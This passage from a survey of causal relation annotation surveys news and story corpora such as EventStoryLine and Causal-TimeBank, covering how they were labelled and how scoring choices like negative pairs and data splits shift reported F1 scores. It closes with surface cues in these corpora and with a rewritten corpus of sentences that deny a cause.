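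Later work supports the way Caselli and Vossen asked annotators for causes, but not their reliance on annotators to think of the pairs. *EventFull* (Eirew, Nachshoni et al., 2024) compared two procedures in preliminary experiments. In one, annotators judged each pair of events separately. In the other, taken from EventStoryLine, they saw one event together with all the events before it and picked out its causes. The EventStoryLine procedure was faster and less tiring, and it produced better annotations.

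Eirew and colleagues' software makes sure that annotators go through every event in turn. To keep the work manageable, annotators chose the 16 to 18 most important events in each article. Three people without expert training then reached an average kappa of 0.78 on causal relations across six articles. This small trial suggests that annotators can cover every pair of events if there are few enough events.

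### Versions and conflicting counts

Researchers have used several versions of EventStoryLine, and scores on different versions are not directly comparable. The corpus's project page, *Event StoryLine Corpus*, describes three of these versions.

| Version | Source of the links | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Experts | 258 documents; 2,265 links, or 5,519 after copying |
| 1.0 | Experts | 281 documents; 2,290 links, or 5,684 after copying |
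| 1.2 | Crowd only | Pairs within a sentence |
| 1.5 | Experts and crowd | All of version 1.0 plus the crowd's links |

The developers recommend version 1.0 for testing against the experts, 1.2 for testing against the crowd and 1.5 for testing against both. One format of version 1.5 also marks whether each link came from the experts or the crowd and whether anyone has validated it. Cheng and colleagues also list a version 2.1 and report that most researchers still use version 0.9.

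Versions 0.9 and 1.0 are easy to confuse because they appeared at almost the same time. The University of Groningen's *The Event Storyline Corpus v.1.0* (2017) has a release date of 2 August 2017, two days before the workshop where Caselli and Vossen presented their paper. The paper describes version 0.9, and the developers confirm on CLTL's *EventStoryLine*, an earlier copy of the project page, that the paper's experiments used that version. But in the paper's online abstract, Caselli and Vossen call the corpus version 1.0.

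Published link counts differ even for version 0.9. Caselli and Vossen report 5,519 links, although their counts of rising and falling actions add up to 5,497. Gao and colleagues counted 5,625 in the release they downloaded, with 1,770 within a sentence and 3,855 between sentences.

Another common total, 5,655, probably comes from a typing error. *ERGO* (2022) gives the same 1,770 links within a sentence as Gao and colleagues, but 3,885 between sentences instead of their 3,855, which brings the total to 5,655. *DAPrompt* (2023) uses that total with the original 3,855, so its figures do not add up.

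Thirty links out of more than 5,000 make no practical difference. The number of pairs a model has to judge varies much more and matters more. Gao and colleagues counted 46,521 pairs of events in different sentences, while *ERGO* has 62,774. With the larger number, about 6% of those pairs are linked instead of 8%, so a model has more chances to propose false links. Caselli and Vossen also counted more event mentions than Gao and colleagues, 7,275 against 5,334. Gao and colleagues left out 639 mentions of types that rarely have links, such as reporting verbs, but that explains at most a third of the gap.

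Webis' *EventStoryLine (ESL)*, a ready-made copy of the corpus for testing current systems, includes only relations within a sentence, so it omits more than two-thirds of the links that Gao and colleagues counted. Its description mentions 58 topics instead of 22. It also does not distinguish events that the text says did not happen from events that did, although the original annotators marked the difference.

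## How later news and story corpora changed the labels

Causal-TimeBank and EventStoryLine have opposite rules on whether annotators may mark a cause that the text leaves unstated. Researchers who built later corpora had to decide this too, along with how much text to label at a time, how far apart a cause and its effect may be, and how strong the connection has to be. Their choices differ so much that a model trained on one corpus often does badly on another.

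### Marking only causal language

Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell (2017), in *The BECauSE Corpus 2.0* (BECauSE stands for "Bank of Effects and Causes Stated Explicitly"), labeled only stated causes, as Mirza and colleagues had. They counted a relation as causal only if the writer used a conventional expression to say so, whether or not one thing really caused the other. This excludes "flu virus", although the virus does cause flu, and "He left. He wasn't feeling well."

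Each annotation starts from a *connective*, the words that every use of an expression has in common. These words need not be adjacent, so "the more" and "the less" form one connective in "The more he complained, the less his captors fed him". Annotators then mark the cause and the effect as whole phrases, and a person or an institution can be a cause.

Dunietz and colleagues distinguish three types of causation:

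- *Consequence*: the cause naturally leads to the effect, as in "We are in serious economic trouble because of inadequate regulation".
- *Motivation*: someone perceives the cause and acts on it, as in "We don't have much time, so let's move quickly".
- *Purpose*: someone acts to bring something about, as in "Coach them in handling complaints so that they can resolve problems immediately". The annotator labels the hoped-for result as the cause, because the wish for it prompts the coaching.

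Motivation and purpose make up nearly 45% of the causal instances. A separate label records whether the cause promotes or inhibits the effect, which distinguishes a regulation that prevents a crisis from one that produces it. Causal-TimeBank would not distinguish the two.

The second version of BECauSE also changed the treatment of words such as "after". The first version excluded expressions of time that only suggested a cause. It also allowed only one meaning per expression, so annotators had to choose arbitrarily in 210 instances where causation overlapped with another meaning, such as permission. Version 2.0 let them record both meanings, as in "After I drank some water, I felt much better". They recorded 718 expressions of time that could suggest a cause and judged 255 of them causal. Mirza and colleagues' ban on "after" therefore probably excluded some real causal links from Causal-TimeBank,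 but a program that always labelled such words as causal would be wrong about two times in three.

Causal-TimeBank and BECauSE both annotate explicit causes, but they can label the same sentence differently. Both exclude "kill". Dunietz and colleagues also exclude "linked to" from BECauSE because it leaves the nature of the connection open. The Causal-TimeBank guidelines give a sentence about an earthquake "linked to a tsunami" as a model case, but it would get no causal label in BECauSE.

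### Asking what common sense suggests

Mostafazadeh, Grealish and colleagues (2016), in *CaTeRS*, wanted to help programs learn how everyday events usually follow one another. They annotated five-sentence stories about ordinary life and defined causal relations by what a reader would expect, given the story:

- A *causes* B if B most probably happens as a result of A, as in "Harry fell and skinned his knee".
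- A *enables* B if B most probably doesn't happen without A, as in "Karla earned more money and finally bought a house".
- A *prevents* B if B most probably doesn't happen as a result of A.

A fourth relation covers causes that end something, as when a famine ends a war. Annotators also recorded how the two events overlap in time, because a cause can continue while its effect happens, such as when a fire burns down a house. This gave them nine causal labels and four purely temporal ones.

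Four experts annotated the same 20 stories and agreed moderately on the links, with a kappa of 0.49, or 0.51 after the researchers added links that followed logically from others. The kappa covers all 13 labels, and only 488 of the 2,715 links in the finished corpus are causal, so it is a weak measure of how well the experts agreed on causes. It also leaves out disagreements about what counts as an event, because the researchers compared links only between events that all four experts had marked.

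### Labelling whole sentences

*The Causal News Corpus* (Tan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues, 2022) asked annotators to read single sentences from news about protests and decide whether each contained a causal relation, rather than to find pairs of events. Every "not causal" label therefore records a decision, whereas in EventStoryLine it can also mean that nobody considered the pair. However, the labels don't identify the cause or the effect (a later version adds them), and they miss causal links between sentences. Tan and colleagues estimate that this excludes between a tenth and a fifth of causal examples. The loss would be much larger for a corpus like EventStoryLine, where most links cross sentence boundaries by Gao and colleagues' count.

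The definition comes from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles in which annotators labelled how clauses relate. A sentence is causal if one part gives the reason, explanation or justification for another. That includes purposes and conditions, so "The strike will continue till our demands are conceded" is causal even though the demands have not been conceded. Annotators checked each sentence with five tests, such as whether a reader could ask "why?" about the effect and find the answer in the sentence. A report that a group chased a man and that he "was hacked to death" failed these tests, although an annotator looking for explanations, as in EventStoryLine, might well link the chase to the killing.

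Even with these tests, the expert annotators often disagreed. Although the researchers revised the guidelines during the early rounds, overall agreement was only 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works for more than two annotators. A curator settled the ties. Crowd workers did worse. Tan and colleagues gave each of 50 sentences, half of them causal, to five workers, along with the guidelines. The workers answered "causal" 192 times out of 250 and matched the experts 48% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. The test was hard because the experts had disagreed on about half of the sentences.

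### Linking events across a document

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *MAVEN-ERE*, annotated 4,480 English Wikipedia articles. Judging every pair of events in a long article would have taken too long, so they split the work into stages:

1. Annotators grouped mentions of the same event, so that later annotators had to judge each event only once.
2. They placed the events on a timeline.
3. They looked for causal links only between events where one started before the other.

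Annotators marked a link as a *cause* if the first event made the second inevitable, and as a *precondition* if the second would not have happened without the first. Preconditions make up 82% of the links, so a model asked whether A "caused" B could reasonably answer no for many of these pairs.

Wang and colleagues also treat causation as transitive, which Caselli and Vossen did not. In the earthquake sentence from the previous section, an annotator could mark the two links that run through "collapsed" and let software add the one from "earthquake" to "trapped". Nearly a quarter of the causal links follow from others this way. The rule saves work and adds links that annotators miss, but it also connects the two ends of every long chain, even where a reader would hesitate to.

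Causes and effects are further apart in this corpus than in earlier ones. Wang and colleagues count an average of 92 words between them, compared with 76 in EventStoryLine and 11 in Causal-TimeBank. A fine-tuned model improved with more training articles, but the gains had almost stopped by the time it had them all, and its F1 was still only about 0.31. *CausalSense* (2026) is larger, with more than 500,000 sentences, some of them synthetic.

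### Using one definition in five languages

*MECI* (Lai, Pouran Ben Veyseh and colleagues, 2022) applied one set of guidelines to Wikipedia passages in English, Danish, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu. The passages are five sentences long and describe accidents, natural disasters, conflicts and economic crises. The guidelines come from EventStoryLine and allow causal links that the text doesn't state explicitly, but *MECI* describes the relation more narrowly, as causing, enabling or preventing. In one example, a train "derailed, running into the supports of a road bridge", and only a comma joins the cause to the effect.

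| Corpus | Texts | What gets a label | Test for a cause | Causal labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECauSE 2.0 | 5,380 sentences, mostly from newspapers | Connective, cause and effect phrases | The writer uses a causal expression | 1,803 | F1 0.77 on connectives |
| CaTeRS | 320 short stories | Event pair | Common sense, given the story | 488 | Kappa 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Causal News Corpus | 3,559 sentences of protest news | Sentence | One part gives a reason for another | 1,957 | Alpha 0.35 |
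| MAVEN-ERE | 4,480 Wikipedia articles | Event pair | Effect inevitable, or impossible without the cause | 57,992 | Kappa 0.70 |
| MECI | 3,591 Wikipedia passages | Event pair | Causing, enabling or preventing, stated or not | 11,055 | Kappa 0.58 (Danish) to 0.80 (English) |

### Putting the corpora into one format

Researchers have to convert these corpora before using several of them together. *UniCausal* (Tan, Zuo and Ng, 2022) combines six: BECauSE 2.0, Causal-TimeBank, EventStoryLine, the Penn Discourse Treebank, AltLex and SemEval-2010 Task 8. AltLex collects less common causal wordings such as "this may help explain why", and SemEval-2010 Task 8 labels relations between noun phrases in sentences from the web. *UniCausal* recasts the data as three tasks much like those in the first section, which are judging whether a passage is causal, finding cause and effect phrases, and judging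 whether a pair is causal.

Causal-TimeBank and EventStoryLine mark only single words, so they are missing from the second task. EventStoryLine is also missing from the third, so it contributes only labels for whole passages, even though it was built to link pairs of events. The Penn Discourse Treebank supplies 71% of the examples for the first task, so a score on the combined data is mostly a score on Wall Street Journal articles.

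Webis has since built Causalatee, a Python toolkit that converts causal datasets to shared formats. Causalatee's *Datasets* lists 17 entries, but these include both UniCausal and all six corpora it contains. The "Sentences" column mixes several kinds of count, such as the number of causal links for CaTeRS and the number of causal sentences alone for the Causal News Corpus.

Published counts for BECauSE vary widely. Dunietz and colleagues report 1,803 causal instances in 5,380 sentences. Causalatee gives 1,803 as the number of sentences, although its page on the corpus offers only 453 training and 17 test examples. UniCausal includes 950 passages from BECauSE, and Wang and colleagues report only 110 causal links in the corpus.

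Conversion also discards information, because triples in the Webis format cannot distinguish a cause from a precondition or a consequence from a motive. In *ClimateCause* (2026), a corpus of climate reports, experts instead recorded the type of each relation, its place and time, and how cause and effect vary together.

A harder problem is that one corpus can label a sentence causal while another leaves it unmarked. "Speculation about Coniston has caused the stock to rebound" is plainly causal under BECauSE's rules. The Penn Discourse Treebank's annotators left such sentences unmarked because they labelled relations between clauses, and "speculation about Coniston" isn't a clause. Hagen and colleagues review several attempts at a unified scheme, including UniCausal, and conclude that nobody has settled what counts as causal or which words to mark.

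### Training on one corpus and testing on another

Researchers can measure how much these differences matter by training a model on one corpus and testing it on another. For the Causal News Corpus, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on several training sets and tested each version on the same 311 sentences from their corpus.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
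| Causal News Corpus | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Penn Discourse Treebank | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Causal-TimeBank | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Causal-TimeBank, half causal and half not | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| None (always answer "causal") | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The model trained on Causal-TimeBank was right four times in five when it labeled a sentence causal, but it missed five in six of the causal sentences. A narrow definition of causality can explain only part of this pattern. Discarding most of the non-causal training sentences closed about two-thirds of the gap in F1. Only 18% of the Causal-TimeBank examples were causal, compared with 57% of the test sentences, and the model had apparently learned to label few sentences causal.

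The remaining gap does look like a difference in definition, because it runs mostly one way. Tan and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing or for labeling everything causal. On the balanced version of Causal-TimeBank, a model trained on the Causal News Corpus scored 0.59, close to the 0.65 of a model trained on Causal-TimeBank itself. On the Causal News Corpus, a model trained on that corpus scored 0.62, but one trained on Causal-TimeBank scored only 0.32. We would expect this if most examples labeled causal in Causal-TimeBank also fit the Causal News Corpus's definition, but not the reverse. The test on Causal-TimeBank may have been a little too easy, though, because some of its causal examples ran to several sentences and the non-causal ones never did, so length alone was a clue.

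Tan and colleagues ran the same kind of test on whole passages for UniCausal. The table shows F1 for three of the six corpora. The last row is calculated from the number of causal passages in each test set.

| Training data | Tested on Causal-TimeBank | Tested on EventStoryLine | Tested on Penn Discourse Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-TimeBank | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| EventStoryLine | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
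| Penn Discourse Treebank | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| All six corpora | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| None (always answer "causal") | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Models trained on EventStoryLine barely beat always answering "causal" when tested on Causal-TimeBank, and models trained on Causal-TimeBank did far worse than that baseline when tested on EventStoryLine. Both corpora consist of news, so a difference in subject matter probably doesn't fully explain the poor transfer.

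Training on all six corpora lowered the score on Causal-TimeBank from 0.64 to 0.52 and on EventStoryLine from 0.81 to 0.71, although more training data normally helps. The corpora's labels seem to conflict, with the Penn Discourse Treebank having the most influence because it supplies most of the examples.

A model trained on EventStoryLine reached an F1 of 0.90 on BECauSE, but this is weak evidence of transfer. Always answering "causal" would score 0.89, because 41 of the 51 test passages are causal.

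The unit of annotation also affects how well a model transfers between corpora. When the task was to judge a marked pair, a model trained on Causal-TimeBank scored 0.64 on SemEval's noun phrases but only 0.07 on the Penn Discourse Treebank's clauses. The model trained on SemEval scored 0.51 on Causal-TimeBank and 0.08 on the same clauses. "Because" means the same thing in all three corpora, but a model that has only seen short phrases marked as causes may not recognize a whole clause as one.

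MECI uses the same definition of causality in five languages, but scores can still fall when a model is trained on one and tested on another. Lai and colleagues trained their best model on the English passages and tested it on the other four languages. Compared with training on the target language, F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.33 in Spanish, from 0.57 to 0.50 in Turkish and from 0.39 to 0.35 in Danish. It stayed at about 0.45 in Urdu, which had the least training data. The Spanish score fell because the model predicted too many false links. The English passages average 4.7 causal links each and the Spanish ones 1.8, although both pairs of annotators worked from the same guidelines. Some of the drop between any two corpora therefore probably comes from the texts and the annotators' habits.

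## How annotated event pairs become a score

Annotators produce a set of links between events, but researchers need a list of questions with correct answers to score a model. Most researchers convert the links into questions with a procedure that Gao and colleagues used for EventStoryLine in 2019. A small change in this procedure can raise a system's F1 more than a better design does.

### From links to questions

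*Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (Zhao and Yan, 2026) gives an example from EventStoryLine. One sentence reports that an earthquake shook southern Iran, "flattening seven villages and killing 10 people", and the next gives the magnitude of "the quake". Suppose the marked events are "earthquake", "flattening", "killing" and "quake". The procedure then has seven steps.

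1. Take the event mentions that the annotators marked, so that the model doesn't have to find events itself.
2. Pair each mention with every other. Four mentions make six pairs, and $n$ mentions make $n(n-1)/2$. An average EventStoryLine article has about 21 mentions and 210 pairs.
3. Label the pairs. A pair with a link counts as causal. Every other pair counts as a *negative*, or non-causal pair, whether an annotator rejected it or never considered it.
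4. Separate the pairs within a sentence from those that cross sentences. The example has three of each.
5. Decide whether the model has to say which event is the cause.
6. Divide the corpus into parts for training and testing.
7. Compute precision, recall and F1 for the causal class only, so that a correct "not causal" earns nothing by itself.

Researchers usually report separate scores for EventStoryLine's same-sentence and cross-sentence pairs. On Causal-TimeBank they normally score only same-sentence pairs because, by *DAPrompt*'s count, only 18 of its 318 links cross a sentence boundary.

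At step 5, most researchers have followed Gao and colleagues in ignoring direction. A model that took the deaths to be the cause of the earthquake would get full credit for the pair. *Identifying while Learning for Document Event Causality Identification* reports scores with and without direction, but comparing its system with competing ones required extending them from two possible answers to three.

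### Splitting by topic or at random

For EventStoryLine, researchers usually sort the articles by topic and set aside the last two topics as development data for choosing settings. They run five-fold cross-validation on the other 20, training a model on 16 topics, testing it on the remaining four, and repeating until they have tested on all 20. The published score is normally the average of the five rounds. For Causal-TimeBank, they use ten folds instead of five. Webis distributes its copy of Causal-TimeBank with a fixed split of 1,885 training and 316 test examples.

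The test parts can be very uneven. Zhao and Yan's smallest EventStoryLine part has 2,404 pairs, 22% of them causal, and their largest has 4,916, 14% of them causal. A program that always answered "causal" would get an F1 of 36% on the first and 24% on the second. Causal-TimeBank has only about 300 causal pairs to divide among ten parts. Even over the whole corpus, a recall of 65% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between systems means little.

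Splitting EventStoryLine by topic makes the test harder. If researchers shuffle the articles instead, a model may train on one report of a shooting and be tested on another report of the same shooting. *Semantic Structure Enhanced Event Causality Identification* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same system had an F1 of 56.1% with the topic split and 64.9% with the random split. This 8.8-point difference is larger than the 6.7 points that the system's main innovation added under the topic split.

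A random split is a reasonable test of how a model would do on more stories of a familiar kind, but researchers can't compare its scores with those from the usual split. *Enhancing Event Causality Identification with Rationale and Structure-Aware Causal Question Answering* (2024) also departs from the usual procedure, using a random 80/20 split and averaging over three runs.

### How the negatives change F1

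Zhao and Yan count 298 causal and 7,358 non-causal same-sentence pairs in Causal-TimeBank, or about 25 non-causal pairs for every causal one. Three hypothetical models show how this imbalance affects the scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 96.1% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "yes" | 3.9% | 3.9% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Right on 90% of causal and 50% of non-causal pairs | 51.6% | 6.8% | 90% | 12.6% |

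The third model finds 268 of the 298 causal pairs, but it also labels half of the non-causal pairs causal, adding 3,679 false links. On a balanced sample with all 298 causal pairs and only 298 non-causal ones, it would still find 268 causal pairs but make only 149 false links, so its precision would rise to 64% and its F1 to 75%.

The general formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + kf}$$

where $r$ is recall, $f$ is the share of non-causal pairs that the model wrongly calls causal, and $k$ is the number of non-causal pairs per causal pair. Only $r$ and $f$ describe the model's behaviour. The researcher sets $k$ by choosing which pairs to test. The next table applies the formula to the third model, with $r$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.5, on several sets of pairs.

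| Test pairs | Non-causal per causal pair | F1, always "yes" | F1, third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample | 1.0 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| EventStoryLine, same sentence | 3.4 | 37.0% | 49.9% |
| EventStoryLine, cross-sentence, as Gao and colleagues count them | 11.1 | 15.3% | 24.2% |
| EventStoryLine, cross-sentence, as *ERGO* counts them | 15.2 | 11.7% | 19.0% |
| Causal-TimeBank, as Zhao and Yan count it | 24.7 | 7.5% | 12.6% |
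| Causal-TimeBank, as Hu and colleagues count it | 31.6 | 5.9% | 10.2% |

An F1 of 50% therefore reflects very different performance on the two corpora. On EventStoryLine's same-sentence pairs, a model can reach it while labeling half of the non-causal pairs as causal. To reach it on Causal-TimeBank with the same recall, a model would have to reject about 93% of the non-causal pairs.

Researchers often discard some negatives during training so that the model doesn't learn to answer "no" every time. Hu and colleagues, for example, kept 30% of the negatives in Causal-TimeBank. This doesn't change what the score means as long as the test set stays whole, but some researchers have changed the test set too.

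*SERE* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prompted a language model with worked examples whose structure resembled that of the question. The model's F1 on Causal-TimeBank was 20.0%. It was 86.8% when the data were prepared as they had been for an earlier system, CPATT, with long passages cut down to the sentences containing the two events and negative examples built by random pairing. On EventStoryLine's same-sentence pairs, F1 was 49.9% without this preparation and 78.4% with it.

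Fewer negatives can't be the whole explanation, because recall on Causal-TimeBank rose from 36.3% to 89.4%, and recall doesn't depend on the number of negatives. The questions about causal pairs must have become easier as well. Dr. ECI, which breaks the task into smaller steps for a prompted model, shows a similar jump on Causal-TimeBank. Cheng and colleagues list it at 13.0%, and at 82.2% with different data processing. They mark the second figure with a symbol but still call it the best result on the corpus.

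Zhao and Yan avoid the problem with *mean accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on causal pairs and its accuracy on non-causal pairs. The third model above has a mean accuracy of 70% on any mixture of the two. But this measure doesn't show how many false links a user would get. One of their small models, fine-tuned on EventStoryLine, reached a mean accuracy of 66.8% on Causal-TimeBank. By their figures, it was right on about 72% of the causal pairs and 61% of the others, which works out to an F1 of 12.8% and 13 false links for every true one.

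Two F1 scores are comparable if they come from the same version of the same corpus and use the same event pairs (including all negatives), the same kind of split and the same rule on direction. Scores on different corpora aren't comparable without a baseline, such as always answering "yes".

### Fine-tuned systems since 2017

Cheng and colleagues collected published scores for about 50 systems. The table gives a selection, for same-sentence pairs scored without regard to direction. It leaves out CPATT and the higher Dr. ECI figures. For SemSIn, Hu and colleagues' system, it gives the topic-split score instead of the random-split score in their survey.

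| Year | System | EventStoryLine | Causal-TimeBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Always "yes" | 36.6% | 7.5% |
| 2017 | LSTM, an early neural network for text | 37.4% | 25.8% |
| 2019 | Document-wide solver (Gao and colleagues) | 44.6% | |
| 2020 | Added knowledge (Liu, Chen and Zhao) | 50.1% | 44.1% |
| 2021 | LearnDA, with machine-made training examples | 52.6% | 51.9% |
| 2022 | *ERGO* | 63.9% | 61.7% |
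| 2023 | SemSIn (Hu and colleagues) | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| 2023 | *DAPrompt* | 68.5% | 65.9% |
| 2024 | DiffusECI | 71.4% | 75.4% |
| 2025 | LKCER | 69.8% | 67.3% |

The first neural models barely improved on using no model on EventStoryLine. On Causal-TimeBank, the LSTM did worse than Mirza and Tonelli's 2014 classifier, which scored 33.9%, and much worse than a later version with rules for causal verbs, which scored 43.2%. A person can write a rule for "because" without any training data, but a neural network has to learn from examples, and Causal-TimeBank has only about 300 causal pairs.

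Fine-tuning a pre-trained model such as BERT was the obvious remedy, but early results were modest. In 2020, Liu, Chen and Zhao, in *Knowledge Enhanced Event Causality Identification with Mention Masking Generalizations*, got an F1 of only 38.2% on EventStoryLine and 34.9% on Causal-TimeBank from BERT alone. They thought BERT lacked background knowledge, so they looked up each event in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "earthquake causes tsunami", and gave BERT these facts as text along with the sentence. This raised F1 on EventStoryLine to 41.8%.

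Background knowledge can also mislead. Liu and colleagues point out that a sentence may mention an earthquake and a tsunami only to say that both are natural disasters. The database fact is then true, but the sentence makes no causal claim. They therefore trained a second copy of BERT on sentences with the event words hidden, and a small network to weight the two copies. The full system reached 50.1%.

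Other researchers used the rest of the article. Gao and colleagues observed that most causal links in a news report involve its one or two main events. In one of their examples, crossfire and a ricochet lead up to a killing, the main event, and an accusation and a trial follow. Their system first estimated a probability for each pair separately. A solver then chose all the document's links at once, balancing these probabilities against several preferences. It favoured links to the two most frequently mentioned events and to events in the opening sentence, and it ruled out links between clauses that the writer contrasts.

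The solver raised F1 from 40.7% to 44.6% within sentences and from 33.1% to 40.6% between sentences. Some of the cross-sentence gain may come from the links that Caselli and Vossen copied automatically, which favour frequently mentioned events.

*ERGO* replaced such hand-written preferences with a neural network that works on a graph whose nodes are pairs of events. Its results for the pairs A–B and B–C can therefore influence its answer for A–C. It scored 47.1% on cross-sentence pairs. The best cross-sentence scores since then are about 61%, from DiffusECI in 2024 and the graph-based EHNEM in 2025.

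SemSIn, a system by Hu and colleagues, uses a parser to convert the sentence into a network of meanings that records who did what to whom. One component gathers information from the parts of the network around each event, and another follows the shortest path between the two events. BERT processes the original sentence, and a classifier combines all three results.

In one test sentence, a tremor sparked a tsunami that killed 170,000 people. BERT alone missed the link between the tremor and the deaths, but SemSIn found it through the tsunami. SemSIn scored 49.4% on EventStoryLine without its two structural components, the surroundings of each event and the path between the events. Adding the surroundings raised the score by 1.5 points, adding the path raised it by 3.0, and adding both raised it by 6.7. The parser handles only one sentence at a time, so the method doesn't work for events in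 different sentences.

It is hard to say how much of the rise in scores since 2020 came from ideas like these. Plain BERT scores 38.2% on EventStoryLine in Liu and colleagues' paper and 52.0% in the survey by Cheng and colleagues. The second figure is higher than the score of Liu and colleagues' full system, so careful training may account for much of the apparent progress in design.

Scores on EventStoryLine's same-sentence pairs have stayed around 70% since 2023. LKCER, which adds knowledge written by a large language model, scored slightly lower in 2025 than DiffusECI had in 2024. In 2026, Zhao and Yan fine-tuned very small general-purpose models on written-out reasoning to stop them from calling nearly every pair causal. Judging by its error rates, the better model reached an F1 of about 40% on EventStoryLine. That beats the roughly 30% that always answering "causal" would score on their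 test pairs, but is far behind the specialised systems.

### Agreement as a rough ceiling

Some models score higher than the agreement between annotators, which is measured with the Dice coefficient and can be compared with F1 because the two work alike. For links, agreement was 0.638 on EventStoryLine and, as Mirza reports, 0.73 on Causal-TimeBank. DiffusECI scores 71.4% on EventStoryLine and 75.4% on Causal-TimeBank, and LKCER also scores above the agreement figure on EventStoryLine.

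A model can match the annotators better than they match each other. Suppose that 100 pairs in a set of articles fit the guidelines, and that each of two annotators marks a random 64 of them and nothing else. They will have about 41 pairs in common, for a Dice score of 0.64. A model that marks all 100 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 64% against either annotator, so its F1 is 78%. If the annotators' mistakes are mostly oversights, the highest F1 a model can reach is well above their agreement.

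EventStoryLine's experts searched whole articles for causal links, whereas a model answers a ready-made list of questions. The scores around 70% cover only event pairs within a sentence, and both agreement figures come from small samples.

Caselli and Inel's crowd workers provide a closer comparison, because they also judged ready-made pairs within sentences. Their best F1 against the experts was 46.9% when direction didn't count. Every system in the table from 2020 onwards scores higher on EventStoryLine. The workers could understand the news, but they had no guidelines or examples, while the systems had trained on the experts' links.

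## Surface cues in the annotated corpora

The fine-tuned systems that outscored the crowd workers had trained on thousands of pairs labelled by the same two experts. A model can learn from such labels what the experts accepted as an explanation, but it can also learn *surface cues*, features of the wording or the dataset that let it predict the gold label without causal reasoning. The news corpora contain at least four such cues: causal signals, short distances between events, event words that recur in stories of the same kind, and links that Caselli and Vossen copied from one mention of an event to another.

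### Causal signals

Causal signals predict the labels in Causal-TimeBank because its annotation rules required a causal construction. They are much rarer in EventStoryLine, where only about 5% of the hand-marked links are explicitly causal. Mirza and Tonelli's 2014 classifier relied on causal signals, since its F1 fell by more than half without them.

Relying on "because" isn't necessarily a fault. If the task is to report what a text says, the word is about the best evidence there is, and human readers use it too. But a model also has to work out which events the word connects and whether the writer asserts the connection. The rule-based program of 2014 connected the wrong events when it linked "acquire", rather than "withdrew", to Mesa's failure to respond. Sentences that deny a cause are a good test of whether a model recognizes what the writer asserts.

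### Sentences that deny a cause

"Sugar does not cause hyperactivity" has a causal verb and two plausible events, but the writer denies the link between them. Corpus makers have mostly neglected such sentences, and some have labelled them as causal. Hagen and colleagues point to PolitiCause, a corpus of political texts whose annotators were told to label statements about failed policies ("The policy did not improve the situation") as causal.

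Hagen and colleagues started from the second version of the Causal News Corpus, the collection of sentences from protest news. They rewrote about half of its causal sentences by hand so that each denied the relation it used to state. A writer can do this in several ways:

- negate the relation directly, as in "Not a single person was left stranded by the strike"
- report that the effect happened "despite" the supposed cause
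- report the cause without its effect, as in "He told a joke and no one laughed"
- reject somebody else's claim, as in "It is wrongly claimed that A causes B".

A sentence counts as a denial only if it explicitly rules out the relation or if a reader could otherwise have imagined one. "A prevents B" doesn't count as a denial.

Hagen and colleagues first tried using a language model for the rewriting. In one original sentence, a South African party condemns members of another party for interrupting its campaign. The rewriters changed this so that the party did not condemn them despite the interruption. GPT-4o instead had the party condemn members who "did not interrupt" the campaign, which still gives a reason for the condemnation. The researchers also worried that a model would write sentences that are easy for other models.

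Two annotators then relabelled the whole corpus. They reached a kappa of 0.69 on a first sample of 100 sentences, discussed their disagreements and added two rules. Under the first, two events with a common cause are unrelated if the text doesn't mention that cause. Under the second, a purpose is causal when it describes a trigger or an immediate result, but not when it is an abstract goal, such as making one's dreams come true by moving to America. On a balanced sample of 300 sentences, kappa rose to 0.74. The corpus had 892 sentences that state a cause, 910 that deny one and 1,613 that do neither.

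Hagen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, once on the original corpus and once on the rewritten one. They tested both versions on the same 340 sentences, none of which were in the training data.

| Test sentences | Number | Called causal after training without denials | Called causal after training with denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a cause | 80 | 63 | 56 |
| Deny a cause | 105 | 50 | 3 |
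| Neither | 155 | 28 | 24 |

The model trained without denials labelled 48% of them causal, compared with 79% of the sentences that do state a cause and 18% of the unrelated sentences. It was therefore somewhat sensitive to negation, but the causal wording left in the denials still strongly biased it towards the wrong label.

The model did worse on the rewritten versions of its own training sentences, classifying 492 of 803 denials (61%) as causal. Hagen and colleagues suggest that it had overfit to causal sentences like "A causes B", which look very similar to "A does not cause B".

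Training on denials almost removed the error. The second model correctly identified 99 of the 105 denials. It was slightly worse than the first at recognizing sentences that state a cause, finding seven fewer of the 80, and it mistook only six of the original corpus's 185 causal sentences for denials.

The researchers have since renamed the corpus the Countercausal News Corpus and revised its labels, moving at least 178 sentences out of the "neither" class. *Causality Detection*, a page of the Webis group's toolkit, still reports that the error is more than ten times as common in models trained without denials.

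Adding denials may have introduced a new cue, though. Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar (2026), in *Shrome at Touché*, looked for words such as "not", "never" and "falsely" in a development set of 502 event pairs. These words appeared with 67.8% of the denied pairs, 15.8% of the asserted ones and 29.5% of the unrelated ones. By these figures, a program that labeled every pair with a negation word as a denial would get an F1 of about 0.54 on the denied class. The paper's four fine-tuned BERT models scored between 0.87 and 0.89, so they had learned to do much more than identify negation words.

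They may have partly learned the habits of the rewriters, who wrote the denials in both the training and test data. The combined system's F1, averaged over the three classes, also fell from 0.90 on the development set to 0.82 on the hidden test sentences, while the competition organizers' baseline scored 0.84.

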